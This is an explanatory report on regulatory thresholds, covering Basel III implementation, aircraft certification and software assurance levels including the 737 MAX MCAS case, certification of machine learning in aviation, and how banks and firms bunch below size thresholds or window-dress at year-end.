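Members agreed to apply the final Basel III standards from January 1, 2023. By the end of September 2026, 47 percent had finished doing so, according to the Basel Committee (2026). That is nine of 19 members if the EU counts as one and Russia is left out. The revised rules on credit risk and operational risk were in force in around 85 percent of members, up from around 80 percent in the Basel Committee (2025) update a year earlier. Only slightly more than 40 percent had the new market risk rules in force, which cover losses on assets that banks trade.

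The United States is among the furthest behind. In 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16 percent. After heavy criticism from banks, the Federal Reserve outlined a revised version in 2024 with an increase of 9 percent for G-SIBs (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026), but neither version took effect.

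In March 2026, the agencies replaced the 2023 plan with three new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The proposals set no compliance date for banks (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

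The American delay has led other members to delay too. The EU has applied most of the final standards since January 2025 but postponed its market risk rules to January 2027, largely so that its banks would not face them before American banks did. The UK moved its main start date from January 2026 to January 2027, saying it wanted to know more about US plans. Concern about fair competition, which is supposed to encourage members to comply, gave both the EU and the UK a reason to wait.

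The Committee had little leverage over the United States during these years because its latest assessments of US rules covered older standards. The US agencies will avoid the automatic non-compliant grade if they publish all their final rules before 2028. The Committee plans to publish its assessment of the new rules in the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the agreed start date.

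## Aircraft certification classes and design assurance levels

Aviation authorities examine each new aircraft design before airlines can use it, whereas the Basel Committee grades national rules after governments have written them. The most influential aviation authorities are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Two classifications determine how much a manufacturer has to prove. One sorts aircraft, largely by passenger numbers, and the other sorts the functions on board, from steering to in-flight films, by the worst effect their failure could have.

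### Classes of aeroplane

US rules for small aeroplanes form Part 23 of the aviation regulations, and those for airliners form Part 25. Part 23 covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats that weigh no more than 19,000 pounds (8.6 tonnes) at take-off. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification of normal category airplanes* (2025) divides them into four levels:

| Level | Passenger seats | Typical example |
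|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | Two-seat trainer |
| 2 | 2–6 | Four-seat private aeroplane |
| 3 | 7–9 | Single-engine air taxi |
| 4 | 10–19 | Small commuter aeroplane |

These levels took effect in August 2017. Before then, the FAA divided small aeroplanes by weight and engine type. Its normal category was limited to nine passenger seats and 12,500 pounds, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Those divisions made sense when light aeroplanes were slow and simple, but modern ones can be fast and full of electronics. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) also replaced detailed design instructions with statements of the result a design must achieve. The FAA meant to keep safety standards the same, except for icing and loss of control, where it raised them.

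In July 2025 the FAA changed the main criterion for an even lighter class, light-sport aircraft. These do not need a type certificate, because the manufacturer declares that they meet an industry standard. Most could previously weigh no more than 1,320 pounds. The new rule, known as MOSAIC, replaced the weight limit for aeroplanes with a maximum stall speed of 61 knots and allowed four seats instead of two. An aeroplane's wings cannot hold it up below its stall speed, so an aeroplane with a low stall speed can land slowly, which makes a crash easier to survive. Designers also no longer have to leave out safety equipment to stay under a weight limit. The new certification rules took effect only in July 2026, so there is little accident data yet.

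### The type certificate

A manufacturer that wants a type certificate first agrees with the authority on a *certification basis*, which lists the rules the design must meet and the version of each. The authority can add special conditions for features the rules did not anticipate. The manufacturer then uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design complies with each rule, and the authority or someone acting for it confirms the result. The type certificate covers only the design, so each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

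A manufacturer that modifies an existing type can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the changed parts and anything they affect must normally meet current rules. Older rules can still apply to unaffected parts and, in some cases, to changed or affected ones, for instance if a newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. As a result, an aircraft can be certified to requirements from several decades. The rules for the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, dated from as far back as 1967, according to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities.

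### Five classes of failure

The FAA's guidance for airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts *failure conditions* into five classes. A failure condition is an unwanted state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all braking, caused by one or more failures or errors.

| Class | Worst effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
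| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew; some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The probability is an average over the working life of every aircraft of the type. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A hazardous failure condition at its limit would occur about nine times. A catastrophic one would occur 0.09 times on average, so it would probably never happen.

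In addition to limiting the probability of a catastrophic failure, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a designer generally cannot rely on one extremely reliable part. The FAA treats the probability limits as approximate. It can accept a calculated probability of up to about three times the limit for a catastrophic failure, and it wants engineering judgement alongside the calculation.

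### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10 percent of them resulted from the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible catastrophe was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

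(1 in 1 million) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

The assumption of 100 conditions was chosen for convenience. An aircraft with 300 conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA still adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. By 2019, the worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash from any cause for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to JATR. That record reflects much more than the probability limit, including better training, air traffic control and backup systems.

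The FAA has revised the classes more than the numbers. It started with three, while European authorities kept "hazardous" as a separate class. The FAA added that class to its airliner rules only in August 2024.

The limit also depends on the class of aircraft. Under FAA guidance from 2011, a catastrophic failure condition may have a probability of up to one in a million per hour in the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, but only one in a billion in commuter aeroplanes. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to some small aircraft too, namely electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

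### From a hazard to a software level

Engineers begin with a *functional hazard assessment*, in which they list what each function does, how it could fail and the effect in each phase of flight. A display that goes blank is often less dangerous than one that shows a believable but wrong altitude, so one piece of equipment can have failure conditions in several classes. The most severe class normally determines the design assurance level (DAL), which ranges from A to E.

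Software developers then work through the objectives in DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and EASA accept. Each objective is a specific result, such as showing that the tests cover every requirement. The counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
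| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Other published tables give slightly different numbers in the last column. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that independence means someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it. The verifier can work for the same company. Developers mainly need independence when checking requirements, code and tests at the higher levels.

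The number of objectives more than doubles between levels D and C, because developers must check the detailed design and code as well as the overall requirements. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires more independent checks and more thorough testing. Suppose a program moves a control surface only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At level C, one test with all three conditions true could be enough to run every line of code. Level B also requires a test in which the surface does not move. At level A, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

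In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, EASA expects developers to satisfy every objective for the assigned level, so they cannot make up for a missed objective by doing better on another.

The standard changes slowly. Work on DO-178C began in December 2004 and took seven years. *DO-178C/ED-12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) says the revisers wanted to accommodate newer methods "without raising the bar", because they thought the previous version already balanced effort and confidence well.

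### Why software has a level instead of a failure rate

Engineers can use service records to estimate how often valves and sensors fail, because these parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in the code can produce the same wrong result whenever certain conditions arise, and nobody knows how often pilots will encounter undiscovered mistakes. The FAA therefore treats a mistake in requirements or design as an *error* rather than a failure, and expects developers to limit errors through disciplined work.

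Testing alone cannot show that software is reliable enough. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a developer would have to run it without a failure for about 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on 1,000. Developers cannot rely on testing every possible situation either. For a complex system, the FAA says, engineers may be unable to identify every state, or there may be too many tests to carry out.

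The drawback is that a DAL measures how carefully people developed the software, not how safe it is. Tables often print "one in a billion" beside level A, but that figure is the maximum allowed probability of the failure condition, not a measured failure rate for level A software. Carefully developed software can also be unsafe if it correctly implements a bad requirement.

### A flight control computer with and without a backup

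Completely losing control of the angle of an airliner's nose would be catastrophic. If the computer that controls it has no backup and breaks down once per 100,000 flight hours, it fails 10,000 times as often as the limit of once per billion flight hours allows. Even a computer that met the limit would be unacceptable without a backup, because a single failure could destroy the aircraft.

Now suppose the manufacturer adds a second computer with its own sensors and power supply, and the crew checks both before every two-hour flight. Each computer has a 2 in 100,000 chance of breaking down during the flight. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is:

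(2 × 10^-5)^2 = 4 × 10^-10 per flight, or 2 × 10^-10 per hour

This is a fifth of the limit. But a backup is much less useful if nobody notices when it breaks. If mechanics check the second computer only every 100 hours, it will be broken 0.05 percent of the time on average. The chance of losing both computers then rises to about 5 × 10^-9 per hour, five times the limit.

These calculations cover only hardware failures. If both computers run the same program, one coding error could disable both, so the program needs level A. Under ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, the manufacturer may be able to use two independently developed programs at level B instead, but only if they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. On the same condition, it could develop one at level A and the other at level C, provided that a failure of the level C program alone would be no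 worse than major.

### A function graded too low

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that could move part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. On both flights, one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was much too high relative to the airflow, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software followed its specification, so more careful coding would not have prevented the crashes.

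Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, explains that this classification depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the resulting movement, counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow an existing emergency procedure. It also assumed that they would respond correctly within three seconds, according to KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator. Boeing used similar assumptions for its other models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

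In the accidents, however, the faulty sensor readings also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement without these warnings. The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which MCAS had also malfunctioned. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew of the earlier flight landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail.

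The classification also determined how closely Boeing had to examine the design. KNKT found that a hazardous or catastrophic rating would have required formal analyses of how individual parts could fail and how failures could combine. A major rating did not require these analyses or a second sensor, so MCAS relied on one sensor at a time even though the aircraft had two. KNKT concluded that one of the missing analyses could have identified this weakness.

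### A design changed after grading

MCAS could originally move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to lower speeds. The Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that this allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified.

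Boeing reassessed the hazard after a change in March 2016 but kept the major rating. Official accounts differ on how thoroughly it tested the system. The NTSB reported that Boeing's pilots had simulated MCAS moving the tail to its maximum, while KNKT found that the tests had never considered a movement of 2.5 degrees. Both found that Boeing had not tested the combined effects the crews would face in the cockpit.

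KNKT also found that Boeing had left the updated analysis out of the safety document it gave the FAA, so the agency's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. An FAA pilot training group did not fully understand MCAS because Boeing's draft pilot manual no longer described it.

The rules for modified aircraft made these gaps harder to detect. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule and that the rule worked for changes considered separately. But the rule did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted with one another, with the older systems and with the crew.

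### Checks delegated to the manufacturer

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization. Many countries delegate in a similar way because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*, summarising a government timeline, reports that Boeing's share of the MAX certification plans rose from about a third to nearly 90 percent in three years.

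JATR did not object to that share in itself. It found that delegation can be safe if the regulator supervises it well, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans independently. The FAA's Boeing office may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with important parts of the design. Boeing employees acting for the FAA also reportedly faced undue pressure.

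The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with KNKT's finding about missing documents. If it is correct, stricter enforcement of the existing process would not have been enough, because the process itself allowed a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

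### Reforms since the crashes

The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and normally activates only once each time the nose rises too high. The FAA (2021) review of the redesign lists reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues to resolve.

Congress also changed certification law in December 2020. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical system, and it must approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on the FAA's behalf. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA expects manufacturers to consult pilots and human factors specialists when verifying that crews will recognise a warning and can respond in time.

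The classification still requires judgement. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, and the manufacturer can still assume that the crew will respond successfully if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

Other reforms remain unfinished. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule. The other is to clarify procedures and improve approval records in the FAA group that evaluates pilot training and aircraft operation.

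### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C works well when engineers can trace each requirement to particular lines of code and test those lines. A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on numbers it learned from data. The code that multiplies those numbers can be short, and a single test may run every line of it, so even level A test coverage would reveal little about how the network behaves in unfamiliar conditions. EASA (2026) therefore wants evidence about the data and the learning process, including evidence that the data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet. It also expects robustness tests, and monitoring after the system enters service.

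EASA sorts AI in aviation by how much people rely on it:

| AI level | Role |
|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Unlike a DAL, an AI level doesn't indicate how severe a failure could be. An assistant that gives a pilot advice is only level 1, but bad advice during landing could be catastrophic. EASA says the evidence should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It applies the same principle to AI tools that engineers use on the ground, which may not need approval if people independently verify all their output.

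EASA has not finished its rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to align aviation with the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of the rulemaking. Draft guidance in June 2026 extended the work to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA says using AI cannot justify a lower standard of safety.

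The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. Systems that keep learning are especially hard to certify because their behaviour can change after the authority has examined it. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) expects continued learning to cause significant difficulties for safety functions until engineers better understand how to assure such systems.

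The British regulator also describes using conventional software to monitor a machine-learning system and keep its behaviour within limits, so that the aircraft does not rely completely on machine learning. For example, a neural network could suggest a flight path from camera images while a simpler program rejected any command that would bank the aircraft too steeply. This works best when engineers can define the danger in advance. A reliable limit on bank angle is much easier to write than a rule for recognising every obstacle on a runway.

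## How firms and designers stay below thresholds

Until 2025, a weight limit gave US designers of light-sport aircraft a reason to leave out safety equipment. Banks, employers and reactor designers adjust to thresholds too. They can respond in four ways:

| Response | Example | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | A bank makes fewer loans | Falls, along with useful activity |
| Timing | A bank cuts its derivatives before the reporting date and rebuilds them afterwards | Unchanged for most of the year |
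| Splitting | An employer runs two companies with 40 staff each instead of one with 80 | Usually unchanged |
| Redesign | An engineer chooses reactor fuel enriched to 19.75 percent instead of 20 | Depends on how closely the sorting variable tracks the danger |

Shrinking is sometimes what regulators want, as with the surcharges on the largest banks. Timing and splitting are often legal, but they weaken a rule without reducing the harm it addresses. An AI developer might split one training run into several to stay under a compute threshold. All four responses can leave an unusually large number of firms or products just below the threshold, so researchers cannot distinguish the responses by counting alone.

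### How economists measure bunching

The standard method for measuring how firms stay below a threshold comes from economists' research on income tax. Emmanuel Saez applied it to US taxpayers in 2010, and in 2013 Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem adapted it to Pakistan, where the total tax bill jumps at each bracket threshold. Researchers sort firms into narrow size groups and fit a smooth curve to the groups well away from the threshold. They use the curve to estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule.

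Suppose a safety rule applies to factories with 100 or more workers:

| Workers | Factories expected from the curve | Actual factories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–94 | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| 95–99 | 102 | 162 | +60 |
| 100–104 | 96 | 51 | −45 |
| 105–109 | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| 110–114 | 84 | 84 | 0 |

There are 60 extra factories just below the threshold and 60 missing above it, so about 60 owners seem to have kept their factories small to avoid the rule. The gap ends at 110 workers, so an owner who would otherwise employ about 110 people must be nearly indifferent between stopping at 99 and obeying the rule. If stopping at 99 would reduce that owner's profit by $50,000 a year, obeying the rule must cost about the same.

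This is probably too high for a typical factory. Another 126 factories still have between 100 and 109 workers, although avoiding the rule would have cost their owners less than $50,000. Some owners may be unable to cut their workforce, but others may find the rule cheap to follow.

The method also assumes that, without the rule, the number of factories would change smoothly with size. That assumption fails if managers round their headcount to 100 or if another law starts at the same size. The method estimates only the cost to the owner, which researchers would have to compare with the accidents the rule prevents.

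### Employers and banks near size thresholds

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, such as sharing profits with staff and preparing a formal plan before large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the distortion in firm sizes around this threshold between 1995 and 2007 to estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. It put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

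Some of the bunching may come from firms under-reporting their staff. Researchers at INSEE, the French statistics office, found a much smaller break at 50 employees in payroll records than in tax returns, where firms stated their own headcount. If many firms under-reported instead of hiring fewer people, the rules did less damage to the economy than the tax data suggest, but they also protected fewer workers.

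In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties on banks with more than about $10 billion in assets and much heavier ones from $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), by Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao, estimates the cost of these duties from the number of banks just below the thresholds, so it does not rely on the banks' own claims. Its estimates are substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own.

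Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the two thresholds grew more slowly after the act, which is evidence that they really did stay smaller than they otherwise would have. A threshold can also encourage sudden growth. A bank with $9 billion in assets that expects to cross $10 billion anyway may prefer to merge with a rival and reach $15 billion, so that it can spread the new compliance costs over more business.

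From 2016, foreign banks with at least $50 billion of assets in US subsidiaries had to put those subsidiaries under a US holding company with its own capital. Assets in US branches did not count toward the threshold. Lawrence Kreicher and Robert McCauley described in the *BIS Quarterly Review* (2018) how some foreign banks moved assets out of their subsidiaries, partly into branches. This did not necessarily make the banking groups safer.

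### Aircraft at exactly 12,500 pounds

Until 2017 the FAA's normal category ended at 12,500 pounds, and US pilots still need a separate qualification for each type of aeroplane above that weight. The Beechcraft King Air 200 and the 300 series of the Twin Otter, both twin-engine turboprops, have a maximum take-off weight of exactly 12,500 pounds.

The Swearingen Metro suggests what designers might have built without the limit. The Metro II of the 1970s carried 19 passengers and weighed up to 12,500 pounds. In 1979 the FAA began to allow heavier commuter aeroplanes. The next model, the Metro III, still had 19 seats but had longer wings and eventually weighed up to 14,500 pounds.

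Manufacturers can sometimes meet a limit without changing the aircraft much. Beechcraft sold its 14,000-pound King Air 300 in a version certified for 12,500 pounds, mainly for European customers who paid air traffic charges based on weight. They gave up some capacity for fuel, passengers or cargo in return for lower fees.

Seat limits have a similar effect, because US rules require a flight attendant on passenger aeroplanes with more than 19 seats. The Cessna SkyCourier, certified in 2022, has 19 passenger seats and a maximum weight of 19,000 pounds, which are the current limits for small aeroplanes. These examples show that a limit can influence a design for decades, since a manufacturer cannot easily add seats or strengthen a wing once the aircraft is in production. Because the examples were selected, they don't show how common the practice is.

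### Year-end cuts at the largest banks

Large banks can adjust much faster, because ten of the 13 indicators in their G-SIB score are measured only on the last day of the bank's financial year. Those ten account for nearly 87 percent of the score. The other three (payments, underwriting and trading volume) cover the whole year.

A bank with 8 percent of the world's privately traded derivatives, measured by face value, gets about 53 points for them. If it cut them by a fifth just before year-end and other banks changed nothing, its score would fall by about 10 points. That could take a bank with 335 points below the 330-point threshold and reduce its surcharge by 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Because the score is a share of a worldwide total, the cut would also slightly raise the other banks' scores.

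Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, used quarterly data on 166 banks from late 2014 to early 2020 to estimate what EU banks' scores would have been at other times of year. The scores of G-SIBs fell by an average of nearly 20 points at year-end, and some fell by more than 70. Without these falls, up to 13 banks would have faced a higher capital requirement in at least one year, three because they would have joined the list of G-SIBs and ten because they would have been in a higher bucket. Together, the 13 banks avoided holding about €31 billion of capital.

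These numbers depend on what banks outside the EU did, which Garcia and colleagues could not observe. If those banks also made large cuts at year-end, fewer EU banks would have changed buckets, though several still would have.

*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025), published by Germany's central bank, makes a broader comparison of large international banks from several jurisdictions over eight years. G-SIBs cut their exposures about twice as much as other banks at year-end, and their exposures rebounded about twice as strongly early in the new year. The pattern was clearest among G-SIBs that were near a threshold or already had a high surcharge.

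This comparison does not prove that the surcharge caused the cuts, because G-SIBs differ from other banks in many ways. They trade more, for example, and trading positions are easier to cut quickly than mortgages. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, addressed this problem by comparing banks according to their distance from a threshold, using confidential data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. For 15 banks, the score was usually no more than 40 points below a threshold. The other 55 were usually above a threshold or further from one.

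Before the surcharge took effect in 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5 percent at year-end. Afterwards the cuts by the 15 banks grew to more than 20 percent in 2019, while the other group's behaviour hardly changed. After allowing for differences in size, capital, type of business and country, the surcharge accounted for an extra cut of 8 percentage points. The 15 banks held derivatives with a face value of €351 trillion in mid-2022, so the effect was:

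8% × €351 trillion ≈ €28 trillion

Naylor and colleagues round this to €30 trillion, about 5 percent of the world total and roughly half of the year-end fall at all 70 banks. The money at stake is far smaller than the face value, which is used to calculate payments and mostly never changes hands. As printed, the paper's formula adds the fall before year-end to the rebound afterwards but divides by the average of the quarters on either side instead of their sum, so it would count a 10 percent dip as 20 percent. If the results use that formula, the effect is closer to €15 trillion, though still about half of the total fall.

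### Could the season explain it?

Trading often slows at the end of the year for reasons unrelated to capital rules. Kotomin and Winters argued in 2006 that banks shrink then because their customers want to hold cash. Banks also cancel offsetting derivative contracts to reduce risk, and taxes and other regulations use year-end figures.

Comparing banks by their distance from a threshold largely answers this objection. Seasonal demand should affect banks whether they score 325 or 370, and it would not start to affect one group more in 2016. Some of the 70 banks also have a national surcharge that is higher than their G-SIB surcharge, so they gain nothing from a lower G-SIB score. On average, these banks made smaller year-end cuts.

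Bassi and colleagues (2023), whose work Naylor and colleagues summarise, studied daily data on repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold reduced the repos that counted towards their score but kept those that did not. A general fall in demand would probably have reduced both. This evidence is unusually direct, but the sample included only six G-SIBs.

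Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, objected in a joint response that the case for reform did not rest on robust evidence of window-dressing. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the largest US banks, pointed out that the effect appeared in only one of 13 indicators and in three of the six years from 2016 to 2021.

Both of the Forum's figures describe the results fairly, but they make the evidence sound weaker than it is. Naylor and colleagues tested only derivatives and repos, so they had no result for most of the other indicators. They found a large but only marginally significant effect for repos. Garcia and colleagues, who looked at more of the balance sheet, found that lending between financial firms also fell sharply. The gap in derivatives was statistically significant in each year from 2017 to 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021, when it was still about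 5 percentage points. With 15 banks in the group, estimates for single years are imprecise, but the average over the whole period after 2016 was highly significant.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers sorted banks into the two groups by their reported scores. A bank may be just below a threshold because it cuts its activity every December. This could exaggerate the difference between the groups, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

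### Discretion, common ownership and narrower bands

Supervisors can override a bank's score, which may already discourage some window-dressing. Banks just above a threshold cut their derivatives less than banks just below one. Naylor and colleagues suggest this is because banks above the threshold expect supervisors to move them back up if they dip under it. But this discretion makes requirements less predictable and gives banks a reason to lobby. Supervisors may also be reluctant to accuse a powerful bank of manipulating its figures, particularly if the bank can say that its customers wanted less business in December.

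Regulators can limit splitting by counting all companies under common ownership as one, as the G-SIB rules do by applying to whole banking groups. Someone must then decide what counts as common control and trace who owns what, which takes time when ownership crosses borders. Counting by owner also does not cover cooperation between independent firms, such as the partnerships that formed around the US limit on debit card fees.

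Narrower bands, which the Federal Reserve proposed in 2026, reduce the reward for crossing any one threshold but put every bank close to one. Suppose five 20-point bands, each worth 0.1 percent of risk-weighted assets, replace one 100-point band worth 0.5 percent. Cutting its score by 20 points at year-end gained a bank in the middle of the old band nothing, but under the new bands it would lower the bank's capital requirement by 0.1 percent of risk-weighted assets, or €1 billion if it had €1 trillion of them. Narrower bands could therefore spread window-dressing to more banks if regulators kept using year-end figures.

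### Averages and the Basel consultation

Averages attack the timing problem directly. Suppose a bank scores 340 for most of the year but cuts its activity enough to score 325 around the reporting date. Using the year-end figure, it falls in bucket 2, which ends at 329. The average of four quarter-ends would be:

(340 + 340 + 340 + 325) ÷ 4 = 336

This puts the bank back in bucket 3, but it could still reach bucket 2 by making the same cut at all four quarter-ends. With a daily average, a five-day cut would lower the score by only 0.2 points. The bank would have to keep its activity at the lower level for more than two-thirds of the year to change buckets, and by then it would really have shrunk.

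Experience with other rules suggests that using averages reduces window-dressing. Garcia and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Allen and Saunders, which found that much of the window-dressing of US capital ratios disappeared when regulators relied more on quarterly averages. More recently, EU banks could calculate their leverage ratio from quarter-end figures, while some other countries required daily averages. Aldasoro and colleagues (2022) found that the EU banks withdrew from repo markets significantly more at quarter-end.

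In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed averaging the ten snapshot indicators and asked whether the averages should be daily, monthly or quarterly. It saw benefits in daily averages because they would remove the incentive to window-dress. Banks would still report once a year, but they would have to calculate the figures every day and supply less frequent averages as a check.

The main drawback of daily averaging is the extra work, which would weigh most on banks far below the G-SIB threshold. Some items, such as Level 3 assets, are also hard to value every day. The Committee considered less frequent averages for these items but warned that banks might then focus their window-dressing on them. It also considered requiring daily averages only from G-SIBs and banks close to 130 points. That would save smaller banks money but create another threshold for them to stay below.

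Industry groups argued that the benefits of frequent averaging would not justify the cost. The Financial Services Forum said it would neither improve the measurement of systemic risk nor reduce that risk. Other bankers preferred quarter-end averages based on figures they already report. These would be cheaper to produce, but banks could still manipulate them, as the example shows.

The Basel Committee called window-dressing "unacceptable" in 2018 but was slow to change the G-SIB rules. Its 2024 proposal included a trial year in 2026, in which banks would report both year-end and average figures and supervisors would use their judgement if the two differed materially. Averages would become compulsory in January 2027. In May 2026, during the planned trial year, the Basel Committee (2026) was still reviewing its work on the problem.

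The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments on October 16, 2026, along with a consultation on the wider G-SIB method. Later that month, Walker (2026) calculated in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the size threshold for reporting from the earlier €200 billion to €350 billion would exempt 60 percent of the banks that have to publish their indicators despite being outside the main sample.

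## Recalibrating thresholds as economies and technology change

A threshold written in dollars or euros slowly becomes stricter, because inflation and economic growth push more firms over it. A US bank that had $50 billion in assets in 2010 and grew only as fast as the economy would have had about $97 billion by 2024. Thresholds in kilograms or passenger seats do not drift like this, but they go out of date when technology changes how dangerous a given weight or size is.

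Regulators have five main ways to keep a threshold current:

| Method | What it protects against | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the law | Officials quietly weakening a rule that legislators chose | It is slow, and lobbying can turn an update into a much bigger change | EU legislators let car drivers use heavier vans if the vans run on alternative fuels |
| Scheduled review | Neglect | Reviews run late or change nothing | CDC must review its select agent list every two years, but the last full revision took almost five |
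| Regulator's discretion | New or unusual cases that the rules did not anticipate | Decisions can be inconsistent, and firms lobby for favourable ones | CDC added hybrids of SARS viruses to its list in 2021 without waiting for the full revision |
| Automatic indexing | Steady drift from inflation or growth | The index or its starting date may be wrong, and it takes no account of new dangers | The Federal Reserve has proposed a yearly adjustment to its bank surcharge formula |
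| Comparison with the whole group | Drift as the whole industry grows | Scores stay flat if every firm becomes more dangerous at once | A bank's Basel score depends on its share of worldwide totals |

Measuring each bank against the group can miss a rise in risk across the whole group. If every large bank doubled its holdings of Level 3 assets, which have no reliable market price, each bank's share of the total would stay the same. No bank would need a larger surcharge, although all of them would be harder to wind down in a crisis.

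### From $50 billion to $250 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress did not index the threshold. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, later said the threshold was too low. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and allowed the Federal Reserve, in some circumstances, to apply stricter standards to companies with at least $100 billion in assets.

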